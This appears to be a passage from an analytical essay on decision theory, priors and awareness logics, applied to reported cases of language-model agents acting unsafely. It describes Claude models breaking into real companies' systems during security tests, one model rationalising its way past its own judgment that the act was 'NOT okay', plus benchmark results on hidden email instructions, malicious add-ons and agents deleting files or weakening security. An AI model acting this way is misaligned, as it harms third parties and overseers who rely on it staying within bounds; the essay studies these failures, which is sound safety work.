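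That last claim is too strong, because an opponent can choose how much to reveal. Suppose there are ten types of predictor who swerve if they expect Alice to dare, and one dangerous type who always dares. Alice divides her prior equally among the types she is aware of. If she is aware of all eleven, she gives the dangerous type a probability of 1/11, which is below the threshold, so she dares. But if she starts out aware of only one of the ten and a dare reveals only the dangerous type, she gives it a probability of 1/2 and swerves. Her partial awareness has led her away from the policy she would choose if fully aware, and she would have done better to stay closed-minded.

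Kokotajlo conceded that an agent's revised prior is probably harder to influence than beliefs it updates on evidence. For instance, a familiar kind of threat would not affect the prior. He thought this might ease the problem but not solve it.

### Where does the new prior come from?

Whether Alice should swerve depends on whether c should have been above 1/10. Macé and colleagues do not supply a theory that determines this, because their model takes such a theory as an input. Reverse Bayesianism would not help, because it only preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities, and Alice had just one type in mind.

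Macé and colleagues mention the principle of indifference, which gives each type the same probability and so sets c at 1/2, but they call this example unrealistic. Its answer also depends on how finely Alice divides the types, as in Pettigrew's example of the two kinds of liberal. They find it slightly more realistic for Alice to consider what evolutionary processes might have shaped her opponents, and how often those processes would produce one that always dares. Ideally, an agent would have principles that gave it a prior for any state of awareness, and could revise these principles on reflection. Macé and colleagues accept that applying such general principles will often take too much computation.

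Kokotajlo doubted that an agent can cleanly separate its evidence from its prior. Alice has to decide what probability she should have assigned to the new type before she saw the dare, but she first thinks about the question after seeing it. Most of what she knows about how people play Chicken presumably comes from experience too. Another commenter worried that the proposal assumes answers to central, unsolved problems about priors, and thought those problems should be solved first.

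A closed-minded Alice also relies on a prior, one that leaves out a type of opponent. But an open-minded agent has to construct a new prior in the middle of a dispute, when its opponent has an interest in which prior the agent chooses.

### Should the prior change for other reasons?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, partly as a result of discussing open-minded updatelessness, concludes that no very satisfactory way of being updateless seems likely to exist, and that updatelessness would not drastically improve bargaining between agents. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) is more hopeful, but would let the prior change for more reasons than Macé and colleagues do. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.)

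Demski objects that an updateless agent may never learn which world it is in. He imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards give large rewards to any agent whose policy is to behave on Earth as an agent that updates on its evidence would. If Alice had this prior, she would swerve when dared on Earth to earn the reward in Lizard World, even though she could see she was on Earth. Her awareness does not grow in this example, because she had thought of both worlds from the start.

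Demski suggests that we are often unsure which prior to endorse, and that an agent should be able to learn which one. Suppose the designers of an AI have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. If the AI could find out which was right, the designers would want it to use that information instead of still treating both as equally likely. Someone who helped write the 2023 proposal commented that they had meant the prior to change only when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on the principles for setting priors.

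Another commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that an agent cannot in general tell which updates are safe. Someone could punish it for learning which prior is correct, just as the predictor punishes Alice for learning about a new type. Demski accepted that his theory would have to assume that such punishment doesn't happen to get clean results, though he hoped the theory would still handle these cases fairly sensibly.

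He made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025), which gives the example of an AI that does not know whether people value puppies or rainbows. It thinks the two equally likely and will find out seconds after someone switches it on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whichever they turn out to value has an expected worth of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless AI does what its designers would want.

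But suppose people care just as much about what the AI would have made if their values had been different. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if they value rainbows, or 100 on average, while following the evidence is still worth 95. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even when it can see that people want puppies.

Demski's solution treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI follows the evidence. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Always making rainbows is no longer acceptable, because it would reduce the result under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. The method has trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites. No policy can then improve the result under both, so the product of the gains is never above zero, and the method gives no reason to prefer even a policy that would help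 under every other hypothesis.

Alice's two types of predictor cause a similar difficulty. Her fallback is to swerve when dared, which gives her −1 against either type. If she dared back with any probability, she would do worse against the type that always dares, so there is no agreement to reach. Under Demski's method she would swerve even if she thought the chance of meeting that type was one in a thousand. She would never crash, but every ordinary predictor could dare her and win, which her commitment was supposed to prevent.

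## What the unsafe acts of AI agents show

Ahrenbach had to infer pilots' beliefs from their actions, and after two of the three accidents he studied, there was nobody left to ask. Researchers often have a fuller record when a language-model agent does something unsafe. Such an agent is a language model connected to software tools, so the text it produces can run commands, send emails or change files. Its developer can keep a transcript of every step, often including the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Researchers can also ask the same model about the same act in a different setting. This evidence lets them check, at least roughly, whether the act came from a false belief, a missing concept or neither.

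### Three breaches during testing

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic found the breaches in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

In each run, the model's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

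In the hatch example, this would be the false assurance "The second feed line is closed". The people who ran the tests believed it too, and they passed their mistake on to the models in the prompt. A realistic target would not have exposed the mistake, since security tests often include realistic details.

Anthropic concludes that the models acted under a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Its description of the transcripts supports this for much of each run, but not for all of it:

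- Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs). The fictional target shared its name with a real company. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company online, assumed that this was the target and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped because the system was real.
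- Claude Mythos 5 (one run). The model published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar said 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered, and it took the real machines that installed the software for scripted actors.
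- An internal research model (one run). The model treated real machines as simulated and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

These cases look like false belief rather than unawareness. All three models had the concept of a real target but were wrong, at least for a time, about whether they had found one. Mythos 5 described the dangerous possibility before it acted, and the other two recognised it later.

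To see where the record supports a false belief, suppose that an attack is safe only if the target is simulated or its owner has agreed to take part. The models' written reasoning then gives the following picture:

| Model and stage | Is the target real? | Is it part of the exercise? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, for most of each run | no (false) | yes (false) | attacked |
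| Mythos 5, after its doubts | no (false) | yes (false) | went on |
| Opus 4.7 in two runs, after recognising the system | yes | yes (false) | went on |
| Opus 4.7 in the other two, after recognising the system | yes | no view reported | went on |
| Internal model, after recognising the system | yes | no | stopped |

According to Anthropic's analysis, models that recognised a system as real and kept going always did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But the report describes such reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. For the other two, Anthropic may have inferred the assumption from the model's behaviour, which is how Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL) attributes beliefs to pilots.

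Anthropic followed its July report with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, which added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's systems. Its prompt, too, had described a simulation without internet access. Secondary accounts disagree about what the models believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the model believed what the environment told it, while noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the assessment contradicts July's explanation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. Until it reports, "false belief" is best treated as Anthropic's first diagnosis, which the company's evidence supports for some stages of the runs but not others.

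### Calling an action dangerous and doing it anyway

Six runs cannot show how often agents act against what they know. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied this with 328 recorded episodes in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether anyone needed them. Another language model simulated the tools, so no real files were at stake. Tang and colleagues turned each episode into three tests:

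- Knowledge. The model reads a short, abstract description of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky.
- Identification. The model reads the full record of the episode and answers the same question.
- Execution. The model receives the record up to the point just before the risky action and continues the task. It passes only if a language model acting as judge gives its next actions the highest safety score.

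The tests covered nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Every model passed more than 98 per cent of the knowledge tests. Pass rates ranged from 60.3 to 88.4 per cent for identification and from 4.8 to 25.6 per cent for execution. More capable models did not have a noticeably smaller gap between identification and execution. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current models.

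Tang and colleagues chose episodes in which agents had already gone wrong and counted anything less than a perfect score as a failure, so the execution results do not mean that these agents behave unsafely four times out of five in ordinary use. The knowledge results also need some caution, because every action in the test was risky and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent. But the same answer would also have scored 100 per cent on identification, where the models did worse.

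The abstract descriptions probably made the risk easier to see. In one of them, the agent deleted the files "without verifying their importance", which is the one fact that matters. The full record doesn't point out the missing check, so the model has to detect it. Similarly, the hurried operator might agree that nobody should open the hatch without looking at the second valve, and still not notice that she hasn't looked.

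Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies. One added safety guidelines to the agent's prompt. The other used the same language model, in a separate role, as a verifier. It read an abstract description of each action the agent proposed and sent back a criticism if the action seemed risky.

| Model | Execution tests passed with no remedy | With safety guidelines | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
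| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The same model was both the agent and the verifier, so the verifier had no knowledge that the agent lacked. The verifier's success is therefore evidence against a missing concept as the main cause of the failures. It does not show whether the agents overlooked the risks or gave them too little weight.

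### Safe outcomes without recognition

An agent can also avoid harm without showing any sign of noticing the danger. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 496 tasks with working tools inside sealed environments. They scored what happened ("outcome safety") separately from whether the agent recognised the risk ("security awareness"), each out of 100.

In 181 of the tasks, an attacker had hidden an instruction in something the agent had to read. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 for outcome safety with each of three styles of hidden instruction, but below 25 for security awareness. Li and colleagues call this pattern "silent obedience". They expect it to be brittle, because a small change in the attack might succeed without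 the agent raising an alarm.

That is plausible, but the scores do not establish it. An agent that does only what its user asked will leave the bank statements alone, even if it has no opinion about the hidden instruction. It may also have recognised the instruction without mentioning it. Either way, these results do not conflict with DASL's rationality axiom, which says that an agent acts only if it believes the act is safe. The axiom does not imply that an agent which avoids an unsafe act has recognised the danger. The results do illustrate the weakness of Ahrenbach's proposed monitor, which would treat a corrected input as a sign of awareness.

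"Awareness" means something different in this benchmark than in the logics. To score well, an agent must identify the source of the risk, work out how it could cause harm and respond appropriately. In the hatch example, the first two are beliefs and the last is an action, whereas awareness in the logics is only having the concept. An operator who knows what a feed line is but misses this one would get a low score. Tang and colleagues use "risk awareness" in a similar way to the benchmark.

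Other results in *AgentCanary* suggest that the models did have the relevant concepts. In 110 tasks, the agent used a third-party add-on containing malicious code. In one version, the add-on's written description revealed the harmful part, while in the other only its program files did. Hiding the harmful part in the program files raised the rate of unsafe outcomes from 13.7 to 76.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 29.4 to 82.4 per cent for Kimi-K2.5. The models presumably understood malicious code equally well in both versions, so the rates differed because of where the models would have had to look for it. The scores don't show whether an agent was mistaken because it trusted the description, like the one with the stuck gauge, or inattentive because it never thought about the program files.

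Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher for awareness than for safety on these add-ons. Li and colleagues interpret this as the agent recognising a threat and still failing to prevent the harm. That would be direct evidence against the axiom if the agent recognised the threat before acting, because the axiom concerns what an agent believes when it acts. But they score the whole transcript, so an agent that notices the danger only after running the code still gets some credit for awareness.

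A model, Claude Opus 4.6, also did all the scoring. Li and colleagues chose it after a small pilot study, and it was one of the twelve models they tested. It came first overall with 83.9, against 69.7 for the runner-up. Because it scored its own results, its lead deserves more caution than the differences among the other models.

### Harm from ordinary instructions

*AgentCanary* includes 55 tasks with no attacker, in which the user's request is ambiguous, urgent or hard to reverse. The rate of unsafe outcomes still ranged from 20.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash. Li and colleagues did not score awareness on these tasks. An agent that guesses what an ambiguous request means may be like an unsure agent that opens the hatch on a guess.

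In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such failures in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer much as a person does. Their program, AutoElicit, slightly rewords a harmless instruction and checks whether the agent causes harm. If it doesn't, the program tries another wording, up to ten times. Other models check that each version is still realistic and innocent. The search began from 361 rewordings of instructions for 66 tasks.

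With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search succeeded for up to 72.5 per cent of the starting points in operating-system tasks and up to 60.8 per cent in tasks that used several applications. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, on a sample of 120 starting points, the figures were 85.0 and 86.7 per cent. These rates measure how often a persistent search finds a harmful case, so they do not estimate the danger to a typical user. Human reviewers confirmed only 79.5 per cent of the detected harms they checked, so some were false alarms. When Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed wordings to seven other agents, between 35.0 and 53.8 per cent of the wordings, depending on the agent, also caused harm at least once in three attempts.

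In the paper's main example, a user asks for a new account with limited privileges, and the agent weakens the login security of the whole machine because it thinks this is part of the job. Agents also deleted too much when they were given vague requests to clean up. Jones and colleagues trace these harms to misread intentions, so the agents seem to have had false beliefs about what their users wanted.

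The axiom requires a false belief about safety, but an agent can falsely believe that its user wants a change without having any belief about whether the change is safe. The axiom fits such a case only if the safety precondition includes the user's permission, much as the safety of the attacks in Anthropic's tests depended on the owner's consent. The modeller has to decide whether to include permission, and that choice affects the diagnosis as much as Ahrenbach's choice of preconditions did for Air France 447.

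The study also cannot show what proportion of accidents come from inattention, because its definition of unintended behaviour excludes slips such as clicking the wrong button. Jones and colleagues look for harmful plans in the model's written reasoning, where available, to separate slips from deliberate acts. They call this an imperfect proxy, since the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The same caution applies to Anthropic's transcripts. When Mythos 5 argued that it must be in a simulation, that may have been its reason for going on, or a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

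### Where the axiom comes under pressure

Suppose a model answers that deleting the files would be unsafe and then, as an agent, deletes them. If the answer expresses a belief, the model believes that the action is unsafe. By the rationality axiom it also believes that the action is safe. Axiom D, which forbids contradictory beliefs, rules this out, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong:

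- The answer expresses a belief.
- The model has the same belief when it acts as when it answers.
- An agent acts only if it believes that the act is safe.
- An agent's beliefs are consistent.

The mildest response is that the model does not believe the action is risky in the context where it acts. In the study by Tang and colleagues, models called almost every action risky in the abstract but missed about a fifth of the risks in the full records. The rationality axiom could then still hold, but it requires the agent to believe that the action is safe, and the tests show at most that the agent did not believe it was unsafe.

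This reading also explains why safety guidelines helped, since they may have prompted the models to consider risks they already understood. But it is hard to confirm by questioning, because asking a model whether an action is risky draws its attention to the risk. Its answer therefore does not show what it would have considered without the question. Belardinelli and Schipper's economist made much the same point about implicit knowledge.

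Alternatively, the model may have the belief but not act on it. People sometimes knowingly take risks, and likewise a gap between what an agent says and what it does doesn't show that it lacks the belief. An agent whose prompt mentions only the task may put finishing it ahead of avoiding harm. The safety guidelines would then have worked by changing its priorities. If so, the rationality axiom is false of these agents.

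The best evidence for this reading comes from the two Opus 4.7 runs in which the model recognised that a system was real and continued, with no reported excuse. The recognition and the later acts are in the same transcript, so a change of context is a less convincing explanation. But believing that a system is real is different from believing that an attack is unsafe. Anthropic's report does not show the model writing that the attack was unsafe and then continuing, so these runs cast doubt on the axiom but do not refute it.

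An experiment could separate the two readings more directly by having the agent write down the risks of its next action just before taking it, with no instruction to avoid them. If the agent regularly described an action as unsafe and then carried it out, the axiom would be false of that agent, provided it believed what it wrote. If it usually stopped, the earlier failures were probably due to inattention. The verifier comes close to this test, but it also tells the agent that something is wrong with the action, so an agent that changes course may be treating the criticism as an instruction.

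### Does a language model have beliefs in the logician's sense?

On a more radical reading, neither the answer nor the act expresses a belief of the kind B describes. The B-arrows give an agent a single set of possible worlds. A model does not seem to have such a set if it rates an action as risky when given a two-line summary and as harmless when given the full record.

The logics already allow some of this inconsistency. In Fagin and Halpern's society-of-minds logic, for example, a modeller could give a language model one cluster of beliefs for answering questions and a conflicting one for using tools. This would describe the results of Tang and colleagues accurately, but it would not predict them unless the modeller could say in advance which cluster would control the next step.

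It is also unclear which system the beliefs would belong to. Li and colleagues ran the same models under different agent frameworks, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 overall under one framework and 43.8 under another, partly because the second had stricter tool-use rules and more of the agent's attempts failed early. An observer who inferred beliefs from the agent's acts might therefore attribute different beliefs to the same model depending on the framework.

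A defender of belief operators can reply that B need not describe anything inside the model. Computer scientists already attribute knowledge to the parts of a distributed system from outside, because this helps them predict and design its behaviour. By that standard, the operator works well for Anthropic's internal research model but not for Opus 4.7. An observer who said that the research model believed at first that its target was simulated, and later that the target was real, would have predicted both the attack and the decision to stop. The same attributions would have led the observer to predict, wrongly, that Opus 4.7 would stop as well.

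This difference affects which warning would help. A monitor built on the rationality axiom might have told each model "This target is real". That would probably have stopped the internal research model sooner, but it would have told Opus 4.7 only what it had already recognised in its reasoning. In the two runs where Opus 4.7 concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise, the missing information was which systems were in scope. Anthropic thinks a prompt that made this clear would probably have kept its models off the internet.
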